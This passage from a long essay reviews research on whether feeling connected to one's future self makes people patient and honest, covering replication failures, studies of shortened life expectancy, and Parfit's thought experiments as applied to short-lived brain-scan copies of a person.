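Tests of such prompts on people with amnesia have given conflicting results. In *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice*, Kwan, Craver and colleagues used patients' own plans, such as a granddaughter's birthday party, and found that the prompts could still make patients more willing to wait. Palombo and colleagues used standard scenes, such as spending $54 at a bar in a month, and their patients' choices did not change. The personal prompts may have worked through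 knowledge, since a man may know what his granddaughter's party will mean to him without being able to picture it. About 95 percent of people without brain damage would respond to the personal prompts more strongly than K.C. did.

A longer course of practice did not make healthy people more patient. In *The Vivid Present*, Parthasarathi, McConnell and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 48 people to four weeks of training in either visualization or relaxation. The visualization group repeatedly imagined overcoming obstacles and reaching a personal goal. Before and after the training, participants chose between a smaller sum immediately and up to $35 after a delay of up to six months, with a chance of receiving one of their choices.

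Of the 38 people who finished, those who had practiced visualization were less patient at the end than the other group (p = 0.04). However, they had also tended to be less patient at the start, and the change in patience did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.28). The study therefore found no evidence that the training lowered discounting, and only slight evidence that it raised it. The training did not clearly improve people's imagery either, so this was a weak test of how better imagery would affect patience.

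The researchers also compared imagery and patience in 154 people, including the trainees. Those with more vivid imagery discounted future money more steeply, with a correlation of 0.25. Parthasarathi and colleagues suggest that a good imagination may also make the money available today more tempting. The questionnaire asked about imagery in general, so it can't show whether people who picture their future selves clearly are impatient. But if a vivid picture of the future were an important source of patience, it would be surprising for people with more vivid imagery to be less patient.

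The 2026 trial of the FutureU program is harder to dismiss, because the program did make students' future selves feel more vivid and closer, yet their self-defeating behavior stayed the same.

### Stated belief and felt connection

People who think continuity matters can reply that the monastics were reciting doctrine they had learned. Taken literally, their ratings mean they expected to have almost entirely different temperaments, tastes and goals within a week. Hardly anyone believes that about themselves, and the doctrine doesn't require it, since a person can deny that any self persists and still expect to like the same food next week. If the monastics felt as connected to their future selves as other people do, their behavior is not evidence against the link between felt connection and patience.

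This reply is plausible, but Bartels and Urminsky used almost the same question. If it measures the monastics' feelings so poorly, it may also measure American students' feelings poorly. Students have no official doctrine to repeat, so their answers are probably better evidence of how they feel. Even so, the experiments on patience and giving had people read a short passage about how much identity changes, and it would be odd if that passage could change how students feel about their future selves when years of monastic teaching could not do the same for monastics.

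One possible explanation is that the two kinds of teaching concern different things. The students read that graduation might change their values and characters, which gave them a reason to expect to want different things next year. The monastics learned that nothing underlies their values and characters, which leaves those values unchanged. Alternatively, reading a passage may change behavior less easily than the experiments suggested.

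Meditation might change the feeling of being a lasting self. Lindahl and Britton (2019), in *'I Have This Feeling of Not Really Being Here'*, report that some Buddhist meditators lost the sense that they owned their experiences or controlled their actions. Lindahl and Britton were studying difficulties that arise from meditation, so their interviews can't show how common such changes are. But long-term meditators who no longer feel like lasting selves would be a far better test than monastics in training. If they saved money and kept their promises as reliably as their neighbors, the skeptics would have a strong case.

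One reply to the amnesia evidence is that the patients could no longer picture their future but still knew they had one. K.C. could explain that the future consists of events that haven't happened yet and that he could change it "by doing different things". When asked to describe his personality, he accurately described it as it was after his accident, not before. He had good reason to expect that he would be alive in a year and would still find $100 useful. The studies measured how well patients could imagine their future, not how connected they felt to their future selves. They are therefore stronger evidence against the importance of vividness, which van Gelder's work emphasizes, than against the importance of connectedness.

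Parfit's definition makes K.C. harder for the defenders to explain. Memory is one of the links that make up connectedness, and K.C. remembered almost nothing of one day by the next. He was therefore less connected to his future self than most people are, yet he was no less patient. His character and values did carry over, and those links may be enough for patience. Another possibility is that ordinary patience requires only expecting to be there when the money arrives. K.C. expected that, but a copy that knows it will end this afternoon would not.

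## Do the findings hold up when studies are repeated?

Many of the studies that link future self-continuity to patience and honesty had only a few dozen people per group, and several results barely reached statistical significance, so some may be flukes. The simplest check is a direct replication, which repeats a study with the same method and new participants, preferably many more of them. Researchers have done this for only a few of the key studies, and the results of experiments that tried to change behavior have held up less well than correlations.

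### Letters to a later self

*Letters to our Future Selves?* (2020) reports two direct replications, both preregistered, meaning the researchers publicly fixed their method before collecting data. Laura Quinten's dissertation, *Continuity with Future Selves in Delinquent, Financial, and Health-Related Decision Making* (2020), also describes them and adds two further studies. One of the replications repeated the letter experiment from *Vividness of the future self predicts delinquency*. It had 314 participants, 2.5 times as many as the original, and the letters made no detectable difference to their willingness to break the law.

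The weight of this null result depends on the replication's power, which is its chance of producing a significant result if the effect is real. The original study had about 126 participants. With two equal groups, only a difference of at least 0.35 standard deviations could have reached significance on a two-sided test. The replication had nearly a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference that large. If the letters do make people more law-abiding, the effect is probably smaller than the original study could detect.

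The other replication repeated a 2017 study by Monroe and others, in which writing to the future self led people to make less risky investments. It found no such effect among 463 new participants. This null result is more informative because the letters did make the distant future self more vivid, as intended (d = 0.41, 95% CI 0.22 to 0.59).

Quinten then tried a longer exercise, modeled on the Dutch study in which pupils exchanged messages with an older avatar for a week. For a week, 210 participants wrote emails about future experiences. The exercise had no relevant effect on unhealthy eating, and too few participants smoked or drank much to test its effect on those habits.

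In Quinten's last study, with 211 people, short tasks about the future did not increase physical activity, but self-affirmation tasks, in which people reflect on their own values or strengths, did (d = 0.34). Since this shows that a brief task could change reported behavior in this kind of sample, insensitive measures are a less likely explanation for the null results. Still, all four studies used general online samples. Quinten suggests trying less subtle exercises with people whose short-sightedness causes them concrete problems, the group van Gelder's work was originally about.

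### Reminders and spending

*To Know and to Care* (Bartels and Urminsky, 2015) proposes that people hold back from spending only if they notice that money spent now will not be there later and care about the future self who will go without it. A man who feels very close to his future self may still buy a $1,000 laptop because he doesn't think about his savings. By this account, a sign in the shop reminding him of them should make him hesitate, but a man who feels no tie to his future self should still buy the laptop after reading it.

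The weight c(t) also implies this, because a reminder of a future benefit can count for no more than the weight a person gives to the future self who will enjoy it. *To Know and To Care* (Urminsky and Frederick, 2012), an earlier version of the work, reports that when people had been prompted to think about such tradeoffs, raising connectedness reduced their purchases by making them value future outcomes more.

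Chandler and Kline Struhl repeated the central test in 2026 for SCORE, a large project that checks published findings in the social and behavioral sciences. Reminders again made people less willing to buy, but their effect did not depend on how connected people felt to their future selves, so the replication failed on the point that matters here. Showing that an effect depends on a second factor takes many more participants than showing the effect itself, so one failure doesn't settle the question. But it weakens the support for the claim that connectedness governs spending.

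An older finding has also become less certain. Hershfield and his co-authors cited *Temporal differences in trait self-ascription* (Pronin and Ross, 2006) as evidence that people think of their future selves much as they think of other people, for example by explaining their future behavior by fixed traits rather than circumstances. Adelina and Feldman repeated and extended that work in 2021 and described their findings as mixed.

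### What 86 people could show

In the experiment that bears most directly on honesty, from 2012, people who wrote about staying the same disapproved more of dishonest negotiating tactics. Siam, Kappes and colleagues (2023) registered a direct replication in *(P)REP 2022* but have not made a result public.

In the original experiment, the two groups, of 46 and 40 people, differed by 0.44 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.87. If the true effect were exactly 0.44, an exact repeat with another 86 people would have only about a 50 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference, so a failure would be little evidence against the effect.

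Short writing tasks often have smaller effects. If the true effect were 0.2, a study of 86 people would have about a 15 percent chance of detecting it, and an 80 percent chance would require about 390 people in each group. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. With 86 people, a difference had to reach about 0.43 to be significant, so any significant result in the right direction would have been more than twice a true effect of 0.2. The reported effect was 0.44, just above the threshold.

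### The deception game recalculated

In the deception game, 10 of the 13 students who felt distant from their future selves lied, compared with 5 of the 14 who felt close. Hershfield and colleagues report a p-value of 0.03 from a chi-squared test, which uses an approximation that works best in large samples. Fisher's exact test doesn't use this approximation, and it gives a p-value of 0.054, above the usual threshold of 0.05. This means that if the 15 lies had fallen at random among the 27 students, a split at least as improbable as the observed one would have come up 5.4 percent of the time.

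The difference between p-values of 0.03 and 0.054 is not an important difference in evidence, and Fisher's test tends to be too strict in small samples. The sample of only 27 people is a more serious problem. The gap between the groups was 41 percentage points, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 66. The attendance result, 33 of 45 students versus 20 of 40, is a little stronger, with a p-value of about 0.043 on the same test.

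All seven main tests in the 2012 paper were significant: two surveys of business dilemmas, the survey of negotiating tactics, attendance, the deception game, the anagrams and the writing experiment. Five of the seven p-values were between 0.03 and 0.05. If every effect were real and exactly as large as reported, the chance that all seven tests would be significant would be only about 1 in 20, calculated by multiplying the power of the tests.

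The team may have been lucky, or they may have run other analyses or studies that they did not publish, which was common in psychology at the time and broke no rules. Hershfield and colleagues mention one such study, a pilot. They had planned a comparison group that would list ways their future selves would be different, but dropped the idea partly because the pilot suggested it would not work.

### Publication bias

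Publication bias is the tendency to publish significant results and leave null results unpublished. It can make a weak effect look dependable, because the published studies are the ones in which chance made the effect look stronger.

A systematic review, *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, found 11 experiments that tried to strengthen people's connection to the future or to their future selves, and counted 10 as effective. That success rate is suspiciously high for small studies. If each experiment had a 60 percent chance of a significant result, 10 or more of the 11 would reach significance only about 3 percent of the time.

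The 11 experiments also differ in what they manipulated. Kuo, Lee and Chiou showed people who wanted to lose weight a slimmer version of themselves in virtual reality. These people discounted delayed money less, and afterwards ate less ice cream, than people who saw their present selves. Sheffer and others found that people were more patient after exposure to words such as "self-control" than after words such as "instant". Neither manipulation clearly changes how connected people feel to the person they will actually become, so even if the success rate of 10 in 11 were accurate, it would be doubtful evidence about connectedness.

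Doctoral theses are useful here because students normally report every study, including those that did not work. In Fletcher's thesis, *Me and My Future Self* (2024), people who felt less connected to their future selves tended to picture future events from the outside, as an observer would, and to dwell on what those events would imply about who they were. But when Fletcher led people to expect either change or stability in themselves, much as the earlier experiments on patience had done, neither of two studies found an effect on these outcomes. The outcomes were ways of thinking rather than patience or honesty, but Law and colleagues found the same pattern with responsibility for future generations, where the correlation held but their second experiment found no effect.

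The related effect of imagining future events does replicate. *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting* replicated a preregistered experiment in which imagining both pleasant and unpleasant events made people more patient. Tests of delay discounting can therefore detect the effect of a brief mental exercise when there is one. But imagining a future event, such as next month's holiday, is different from feeling close to one's future self.

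### The correlations with saving and patience

The correlation between future self-continuity and saving has held up best. *Exploring the distribution and correlates of future self continuity* found it again in a national survey with a far larger sample than the 2009 study had. There is little reason to doubt the correlation, but its cause is uncertain because most of the link disappeared after adjustment for other traits.

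The correlation with patience is less certain. In Fletcher's final study, people who felt more connected to their future selves made more patient choices about money only if they rated their own socioeconomic status fairly high. This result came from an exploratory analysis and may not replicate. If it does, one possible reason is that people who are short of money can't afford to wait, however close they feel to their future selves.

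*Connecting with Your Future Self*, a registered set of studies, addresses the mismatch of time scales in the early work on patience. It randomly assigns people to a time scale of 1, 10 or 30 years and gives them choices with real incentives. It also tests whether exchanging letters with the future self strengthens the connection. No results are public yet.

### The correlation with cheating

The evidence linking future self-continuity to less cheating comes largely from the anagram task. Among its 117 students, the correlation was -0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about -0.48 to -0.16, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. No direct replication appears to have been published in the 14 years since, although one would need only about 190 students to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of -0.20.

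Three surveys in the same paper offer some support. Two covered business dilemmas and one covered negotiating tactics. Their pooled correlation is about -0.20, with a confidence interval from -0.28 to -0.11. But the same team ran all three, and it asked people what they would do or approve of rather than observing their behavior.

Other data support one step in the 2012 explanation of the link. Across eight studies with 9,570 Americans in total, Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2023) consistently found that people who felt closer to their future selves also thought more about future consequences. The original correlation of 0.16 (p = 0.05) was therefore probably not due to chance. It is less clear whether one causes the other, because in a 2026 trial the FutureU program made people feel closer to their future selves but did not make them think more about future consequences.

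Students who felt close to their future selves also scored higher on honesty and humility (r = 0.26) and on self-control (r = 0.23). The link with cheating remained after adjustment for both traits, but questionnaires measure these traits imperfectly, so the adjustment removes only part of their influence.

### When a similarity score measures something else

A correlation can hold up in repeated studies and still be misinterpreted. In 2020, Reiff, Hershfield and Quoidbach reported that people who expected to stay similar over the next ten years were more satisfied with their lives at the end of that time. They used a national survey in which adults rated themselves from 1 to 10 on six traits, such as calm, energetic and wise, and then rated how they expected to be in ten years. Smaller gaps between the two sets of ratings gave a higher similarity score.

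In *Does Perceived Similarity Between Present and Future Self Predict Well-Being?*, Weidmann, Alabdullah and colleagues (2024) reproduced this result exactly. People who scored one standard deviation higher on similarity to their future selves were 0.20 standard deviations more satisfied a decade later, or 0.07 after adjustment for demographic traits and initial satisfaction. The researchers then asked whether similarity caused the higher satisfaction.

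Suppose Ann rates herself 9 now and expects to be a 9 in ten years. Ben rates himself 5 now and expects to be an 8, while Carl expects to stay at 5. Ann and Carl have the same perfect similarity score. If similarity makes people satisfied, Carl should be as satisfied as Ann, but if satisfaction depends on how highly people rate themselves today, he should be no more satisfied than Ben. When most people with low ratings expect to improve, as Ben does, most people with high similarity scores will have high current ratings, as Ann does, so similarity will predict satisfaction even if it has no effect on it.

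To separate these possibilities, Weidmann and colleagues put both ratings into one equation, where X is the average rating of the present self, Y is the average rating of the future self and Z is later satisfaction:

Z = b0 + b1X + b2Y + b3X² + b4XY + b5Y²

If satisfaction fell with the square of the gap, the equation would contain the term -c(X - Y)², with c positive. This expands to -cX² + 2cXY - cY², so b3 - b4 + b5 would equal -4c, a negative number. The estimate was -0.03, with a confidence interval from -0.14 to 0.04, which includes zero. People who rated their present selves more highly at the start were more satisfied later, with a coefficient of 0.38 for the present rating compared with -0.07 for the future rating.

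A new survey of 1,250 students showed the same pattern. The similarity score predicted current satisfaction (a coefficient of 0.30), but in the full equation only the present rating did. The term that should have been negative was -0.22, with an interval from -0.52 to 0.03. Similarity may still have some effect, especially since several terms in the equation overlapped too much to separate their contributions clearly. Weidmann and colleagues have removed the support for the claim that similarity predicts well-being, but they have not shown that the claim is false.

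They criticize only scores calculated from differences. Most studies of saving and cheating instead used the circles, which ask about similarity directly. But Weidmann and colleagues question whether direct measures are independent of how people rate their own personalities. Someone pleased with himself may choose overlapping circles because he sees nothing to change.

The 2012 data give some reassurance that the circles were not just a measure of self-satisfaction, at least in that sample. In the second survey of business dilemmas, people listed up to five attributes of the person they would ideally like to be and rated how much they already had each one. The shortfall was almost unrelated to the circles (r = -0.05) and to unethical choices (r = 0.03).

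### Can a weak manipulation refute the theory?

Defenders of the theory can reply that a few minutes of writing can't undo a lifetime of feeling close to or distant from one's future self, and that an experiment that barely changes this feeling can't show what effects it has. Hershfield and colleagues called the manipulation in their own experiment subtle, noted that its effect of about half a point on the seven-point scale was typical of the field, and concluded that future self-continuity is a fairly stable trait that short exercises do not change much.

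This is a good reply to the failed letter studies, and the numbers strengthen it. Suppose the link with honesty is entirely causal and a rise of one standard deviation in closeness makes people 0.20 standard deviations more honest, in line with the pooled surveys. A manipulation that raises closeness by 0.41 standard deviations, as much as the investment letters raised vividness, would then raise honesty by about 0.08. Detecting a change that small would take about 2,300 people per group, far more than any replication has had.

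But the same reasoning casts doubt on the experiments that succeeded. If weak manipulations should produce tiny effects, small studies should almost never have detected them, and the published effects of 0.4 and more must have come from luck, selective publication or something other than connectedness. Anyone who explains the failures this way can't also rely on the 2012 writing experiment.

Stronger or better-designed manipulations would help, and researchers have begun to try them. Christensen, Hershfield and Maglio (2024), in *Back to the Present*, asked people to imagine travelling from their future self back to the present, which made the two selves seem more similar and strengthened intentions to save. In *Virtual reality intervention effects on future self-continuity and delayed reward preference*, 21 people in recovery from substance use disorder felt more similar and more connected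 to their future selves after a session in virtual reality. The delay at which a reward lost half its value to them also doubled. However, the researchers compared the same people before and after the session, so practice at the task or a wish to please may explain part of the change.

*Connecting people with their future self improves health beliefs, intentions and behaviour* reports a proof-of-principle experiment at a Dutch music festival. The results are encouraging for health campaigns but don't bear directly on honesty. The 2026 FutureU trial, unlike the festival experiment, had a proper comparison group. Its participants felt clearly more connected to their future selves, but their self-defeating behavior did not change.

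A fair test of the honesty claim is feasible. The reading and reasoning task in the charity experiments changed rated connectedness by about one standard deviation. If the correlation of -0.33 between connectedness and cheating on the anagrams is causal, raising connectedness by that much should reduce cheating by about a third of a standard deviation. A study with roughly 145 people per group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting this effect.

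## Do people who expect a short life become impatient or dishonest?

A student who learns that she will probably fall fatally ill at 40 may drop out of college, even if she feels as close to her future self as ever. She may simply have calculated that she might not live long enough for the degree to pay for itself. But the news could also make her more impatient and less scrupulous in whatever she does. If expecting a short life changes only the calculation, a copy that is about to end might still work honestly in the time it has left.

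Suppose a degree costs $100,000 in fees and lost wages, then raises earnings by $8,000 a year. Two students both discount future money at 3 percent a year. One expects to work for 40 years and values the extra earnings at about $185,000 today, so she enrolls. The other expects to work for 15 years and values them at about $95,500, so she does not enroll. The two students are equally patient, though someone who saw only their choices might think the second was less patient.

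Choices about the near future can separate the two explanations. If expecting a short life only makes long investments pointless, the second student should still wait a month for a larger payment. She should also return a lost wallet, unless fear of later punishment was all that kept her honest. If her character has changed, she may take a smaller payment right away and keep the wallet.

### Carriers of the Huntington's mutation

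Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disorder that usually appears in middle age and is eventually fatal. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, and a genetic test can detect it years before symptoms begin. *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) compared people who had faced the same risk, some of whom had inherited the mutation and some of whom had not. Because chance determines who inherits it, carriers should not, on average, come from poorer or more violent homes than non-carriers.

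The carriers completed less education and job training. The elasticity of college attendance with respect to life expectancy was about 1.0, so a 10 percent shorter life expectancy went with about 10 percent less college attendance. An earlier working paper by the same team estimated an elasticity of 0.40 for completing college, so the size of the response is less certain than its direction. Data on smoking and cancer screening supported the related idea that people invest less in their health when they have fewer years to gain from it.

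This is the cleanest evidence that people respond to a shorter life, but the benefits of all these choices are distant. A degree brings benefits over a whole career, and screening mostly prevents deaths that would come years later. Even a carrier who was as patient as ever would have reason to cut back on both, so the results can be explained without a change of character. The mutation can also affect mood and thinking before a doctor diagnoses the disease, so some carriers may have left education because they were already finding it harder, rather than because they expected to die young.

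### When AIDS treatment reached rural Malawi

Malawi offers a test of the opposite case, because people there came to expect longer lives. The government began providing free AIDS treatment in 2004, and the treatment reached clinics near the villages in a long-running household survey shortly before the survey's 2008 interviews. *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment*, by Baranov and Kohler, compares how savings changed between 2006 and 2010 among people living near these clinics and people living further away. Before treatment arrived, trends were similar in the areas near the clinics and those further away.

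The villagers had greatly overestimated their risk of dying. Interviewers asked them to show the chance of an event by dividing ten beans between two plates, and their answers implied a 39 percent risk of dying within five years. The true risk for people aged 35 to 40 was about 10 percent. Respondents attended a median of three funerals a month, which may help explain their pessimism.

After HIV treatment arrived, living about 3 kilometers from a clinic rather than 9 added about 6 years to how long people expected to live and raised the chance that they had any savings by 10 percentage points. People living closer also spent more on their children's education, and their children completed an extra 0.3 years of school. The effects were similar among people without HIV, who did not need the treatment but now had less to fear from a future infection.

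In theory, expecting a longer life could lead people to save more or less. People who expect to live past the age when they can work have more reason to save, but people who expect more healthy working years may have less. Baranov and Kohler estimate that each extra year of expected life raised the saving rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

The villagers did not spend more on seed or fertilizer. Fertilizer pays for itself at the next harvest, so people who had become more patient in general should have bought more of it, while people who simply expected to live longer had little new reason to. The result therefore fits better with villagers planning for a longer life than with a change in their character. This is only modest evidence, because villagers who put money into savings or school uniforms had less left for fertilizer.

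Baranov and Kohler also can't rule out that some of the saving and schooling came from better mental health, as people worried less about AIDS. A brief change in beliefs may not be enough to affect saving, however. Baranov and Kohler cite a 2012 study by Rebecca Thornton in which people learned whether they had HIV. The news had no lasting effect on what people believed about their own infection, so the study could not detect any effect on saving.

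### Survival odds and patience

Unlike the previous two studies, *Time preference and its relationship with age, health, and survival probability* (Chao, Szrek and colleagues, 2009) measured how people choose between money now and money next month. It surveyed 175 people in townships around Durban, South Africa, most of them current or former owners of small businesses. They made nine hypothetical choices, such as 54 rand today or 80 rand in 30 days, and estimated their chances of being alive in a year.

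A person with a 60 percent chance of surviving the year has about a 96 percent chance of surviving the next 30 days. If money is worth nothing to her once she is dead, the 80 rand in 30 days should be worth about 77 rand to her today, so her risk of dying does not justify taking the 54 rand instead.

The table compares the discount rates that Chao and colleagues found with the rates that the risk of death would justify. Their discount rate is the share of its value a reward loses per day of delay, a measure that differs slightly from k.

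| Stated chance of living another year | People | Median discount rate per day | Rate the risk of death would justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or less | 36 | 4.3% | 0.14% or more |
| 70 to 80% | 48 | 0.8% | 0.06 to 0.10% |
| 90% | 24 | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| 100% | 67 | 4.3% | 0% |

At a discount rate of 4.3 percent a day, a reward loses half its value in about 16 days. Even a 10 percent chance of surviving the year would justify a rate of at most about 0.6 percent a day. The people with the worst prospects were thus far more impatient than their risk of dying alone can explain, as one would expect if the prospect of death had changed how they choose.

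But the people who were certain they would live were just as impatient. Expecting to die can't explain their choices, and whatever does may also explain the choices of the people who expected to die. People who gave extreme answers about survival may have given all the questions less thought. They may also have needed cash urgently, or doubted that anyone would pay them in a month. The differences between the groups are unlikely to be due to chance, even after a correction for the number of comparisons, but a single survey can't show what caused them.

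### Older people are not clearly less patient

Old age leaves people with fewer years to live, without the violence that surrounds many early deaths. Theorists have disagreed about how this should affect patience, and Chao and colleagues describe two evolutionary models. Alan Rogers predicted that people discount the future most steeply in their reproductive years, while Peter Sozou and Robert Seymour predicted that they do so in youth and old age and are more patient in middle age.

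Small studies have found different relationships between age and patience. In a study of 36 Americans, adults with an average age of about 68 were more patient than college students, who were more patient than sixth graders. In a British study of 123 people, a group with an average age of 75 was the least patient and a group in their forties was the most patient. Among the Durban participants, who ranged from 18 to 91, age was not significantly related to the discount rate.

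*Temporal discounting across adulthood* (Seaman and colleagues, 2022) pooled 37 studies and found that older adults discount delayed rewards about as much as younger ones. The correlation with age was about -0.07, with a confidence interval that included zero. If a shrinking future made people generally impatient, a difference between people of 25 and people of 75 should have been easy to see. The result is still consistent with people weighing the chance that they will die before a reward arrives, because most of these choices involve delays of weeks or months, which most people of 75 can expect to survive.

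In the national survey of American adults, older people felt closer to their future selves. That closeness could make them more patient while having less time left makes them less so, and the two effects could cancel out. Older people also tend to shift toward emotionally meaningful goals, which may change what they want to spend money on without changing how long they are willing to wait for it.

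### Teenagers who expect to die young

Studies of teenagers come closest to showing a link between expecting a short life and behaving badly. In *Might Not Be a Tomorrow*, Brezina, Tekin and Topalli (2008) used a national survey of 20,745 American pupils in grades 7 to 12, conducted in 1995 and repeated with about 15,000 of them in 1996. The pupils estimated their chances of living to 35 and of being killed by 21, and reported whether in the past year they had committed offenses such as theft, assault and pulling a knife or gun on someone.

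Pupils who thought they had less than an even chance of living to 35 were more likely to report each of the eight offenses than pupils who put the chance at about even. The differences ranged from 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points. Brezina and colleagues compared pupils within the same county and adjusted for 59 background characteristics, including family income, childhood abuse and whether the father had been in jail.

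Background characteristics that the survey missed could still explain the differences, so Brezina and colleagues also compared siblings. Of 32 estimates, 28 pointed in the expected direction. When they compared each pupil's answers across the two years, 30 of the 32 did, though only 15 were statistically significant. A stable trait or a bad neighborhood can't easily explain why the same pupil commits more offenses in the year when he is more pessimistic about surviving.

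The comparison between years doesn't show whether pupils expected a short life before or after they offended. They reported offenses from the 12 months before each interview, so a boy who had joined a gang in the spring might rate his chances of a long life lower in the summer. One offender in Atlanta described this kind of reasoning: "I used to always think something bad would happen to me." He thought someone had to suffer for his crimes.

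Brezina and colleagues tried to rule out reverse causation by using expectations from 1995 to predict offenses reported in 1996. All 32 estimates were in the expected direction, and 20 were significant. As they argue, crimes in 1996 can't have caused expectations in 1995, but earlier violence might have. Their listed controls do not include earlier offending, so the results could reflect boys who were already violent in 1995, expected to die young for that reason, and stayed violent.

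*Take My License n' All That Jive, I Can't See ... 35* (Piquero, 2016) followed serious young offenders from two cities for seven years. They were about 16 at the start, when interviewers asked them how long they thought they would live. *Youth who fail to envision future commit more crimes according to study* (Hoover, 2014) reports that those who expected to die young committed more crimes, and more serious ones, over the following years. They were also more impulsive. Expecting an early death may have changed their character, but impulsive teenagers may also take risks that give them good reason to expect one.

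Depression could produce the same pattern. In *Adolescent Expectations of Early Death Predict Adult Risk Behaviors*, Nguyen, Villaveces and colleagues (2012) studied whether teenagers' expectations of reaching 35 predicted suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and substance use in early adulthood. A depressed teenager may say he won't reach 35 because he can't imagine wanting to, and his later troubles may come from the depression rather than from any belief about how long he will live.

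Poverty and violence are even harder to separate from a short expected life. Brezina and colleagues cite a study of Chicago neighborhoods by Margo Wilson and Martin Daly, in which homicide rates were highest where men had the shortest life expectancy. The correlation was -0.88, even when life expectancy was calculated without homicide deaths. But the places where men die young also tend to have worse schools and fewer jobs, and Wilson and Daly did not ask anyone how long he expected to live. The Huntington's study largely avoids this problem because living in a poor neighborhood doesn't cause the mutation.

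### What the offenders told their interviewers

Brezina and colleagues also interviewed active street offenders in Atlanta, and both explanations appear in their answers. Some of the young men reasoned much like the student who skips college. "Next week might as well be next century," said a 23-year-old, who wanted to take what he could now because he might be shot or hit by a bus. A prison sentence that would begin next year is a weak deterrent to someone who thinks this way. He may have the same values as a law-abiding neighbor but expect to lose less by being caught.

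Others had stopped caring about anyone else. A 17-year-old said that because God would take everybody in the end, he had no reason to care about other people and would kill to get what he wanted. Expecting to die young can make prison less frightening, but it is no reason to be indifferent to a victim. This indifference is the clearest sign of changed character in any of these studies, though the men had also grown up amid shootings, and many said they had been shot or stabbed. Brezina and colleagues suggest that exposure to violence may have contributed to such attitudes.

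Most of the men could not say whether they had a better than even chance of surviving the next five years, and said they didn't think about it. Their focus on the present may therefore be a habit they justify by the risk of death, rather than a conclusion they drew from it. One man recalled that his aunts had warned him he would soon be dead, and that this made him want to do "more bad stuff".

### Hardly any of this evidence measures honesty

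The studies in Malawi and Durban gave nobody a chance to lie, and the schooling, training and health choices of Huntington's carriers don't measure honesty either. The crime surveys include theft, but most of the offenses are damage to property or violence. When Brezina and colleagues compared each pupil's answers across the two years, pupils who became more confident that they would not be killed by 21 were no less likely to steal. The estimate for theft was one of two that ran opposite to the predicted direction. Brezina and colleagues also describe an earlier survey of African American adolescents in which those more certain of surviving reported less delinquency. That survey's measure of delinquency included lying, but combined it with shoplifting, fighting and selling drugs.

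No published study appears to have tested whether people with a terminal illness cheat more than others. Nichols and colleagues asked people, including the Tibetan monastics, to imagine having six months to live, but they measured whether people would give up a medicine, not whether they would cheat. A direct test could give the anagram task to hospice patients and healthy people of the same age. It would have to account for pain, medication and fatigue, any of which could change how carefully someone follows the rules.

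Expecting a short life could still make some people less honest simply because they have less time to benefit from being trusted. People cooperate less in the last round of a repeated game, when they have no future dealings to protect. A shopkeeper who gives fair change only to keep her customers has no reason to do so on the day she closes for good, but one who thinks cheating them is wrong still does. The existing studies can't show how many people resemble each shopkeeper, because none included people who knew they could no longer be punished or lose their reputation.

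All of these people also had far more time than a copy would. A young carrier of the Huntington's mutation may have decades left, and even the most pessimistic participants in Durban were mostly thinking in months. They had relatives and neighbors who would outlive them. A Malawian farmer who expected to die within five years could still pay for his daughter's schooling and care what she would think of him after his death.

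## Who would count as the future self of a copy?

A copy that ended would leave behind the original human, who might live for decades more and would be far more like the copy than a Malawian farmer's daughter is like her parent. Whether the copy has a future self depends on whether it regards that human, or anyone else, as a later version of itself.

Suppose a machine scans Hugh's brain at nine in the morning, and a computer immediately starts a copy that will read inspection records for the old bridge until five and then end. At ten o'clock, the most obvious candidate for the copy's future self is the same copy at eleven. Other candidates include Hugh himself and a sibling copy from the same scan, which is adding up the builders' estimates. Tomorrow Hugh may start another copy from that scan, which will wake up thinking it is nine o'clock today. He could also start a successor that inherits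 the first copy's notes, or even its memories of the day.

### A dying man talks to his replica

Parfit imagined traveling by a machine that scans him on Earth, destroys his body and sends his blueprint to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica. After he has made the trip many times, a new scanner leaves his body intact but damages his heart, and he learns that he will die within days. He talks by video to his replica, who promises to care for his children and finish his book. Parfit called this the Branch-Line Case because the man on Earth is on a short branch, while the main line continues for forty years on Mars.

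Parfit concluded that having a replica is about as good as ordinary survival. He thought what matters in survival is connectedness or continuity, whatever its cause. The replica has his memories, intentions and character, and lacks only their usual cause, the continued existence of the same brain. Parfit compared this to artificial eyes that give blind people normal sight. It would be odd to refuse the eyes just because they are not the usual cause of sight.

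The replica will never remember the dying man's last few days. Parfit replied that people already forget parts of their lives in this way. Some sleeping pills erase the memory of the last half hour before sleep. A person who solves a problem in that half hour has to write himself a letter, because he may not remember the solution in the morning. Parfit once found such a letter under his razor and had no memory of writing it. Like the letter writer, the copy has to pass on what it has worked out in its report on the bridge, because Hugh won't learn it any other way.

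A critic can accept the story about the pill but reject the comparison, because the man on Earth won't wake up on Mars. The man who takes the pill is the same man who wakes up, and that may be why losing half an hour doesn't trouble him.

The pill also leaves only one person awake at a time, whereas the dying man and his replica can talk to each other. Parfit addressed this with a second comparison, in which he imagines dividing his mind for ten minutes during a physics exam. Each half is unaware of the other's thoughts, but both streams of thought are his. Sibling copies working on two parts of a question are rather like this, except that the halves of Parfit's mind later reunite, while only a copy's answer goes back to Hugh when the copy ends.

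Parfit accepted that a long separation would matter. If the replica had lived its own life for forty years, having it would be better than ordinary death but not nearly as good as survival. A separation of ten minutes would hardly matter. This suggests a rough way to rank the candidates, by adding the time each has lived apart from the copy since the scan to the time the copy has lived apart from them. At ten o'clock, Hugh and the copy have each lived one hour that the other does not share, so they are two hours apart. The sibling and the copy are also two hours apart. A copy that starts tomorrow from the same scan will lack only what the first copy has experienced since nine.

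These gaps are tiny, but an old scan would widen the gap between Hugh and his copy. If the scan is ten years old, Hugh has had ten years of experience that the copy lacks, so the copy is about as connected to him as an ordinary person is to himself in ten years. Psychologists usually ask about that same distance with their overlapping circles. If connectedness is what matters, a copy from this morning's scan would have more reason to care about Hugh's future than a copy from a scan made in his youth.

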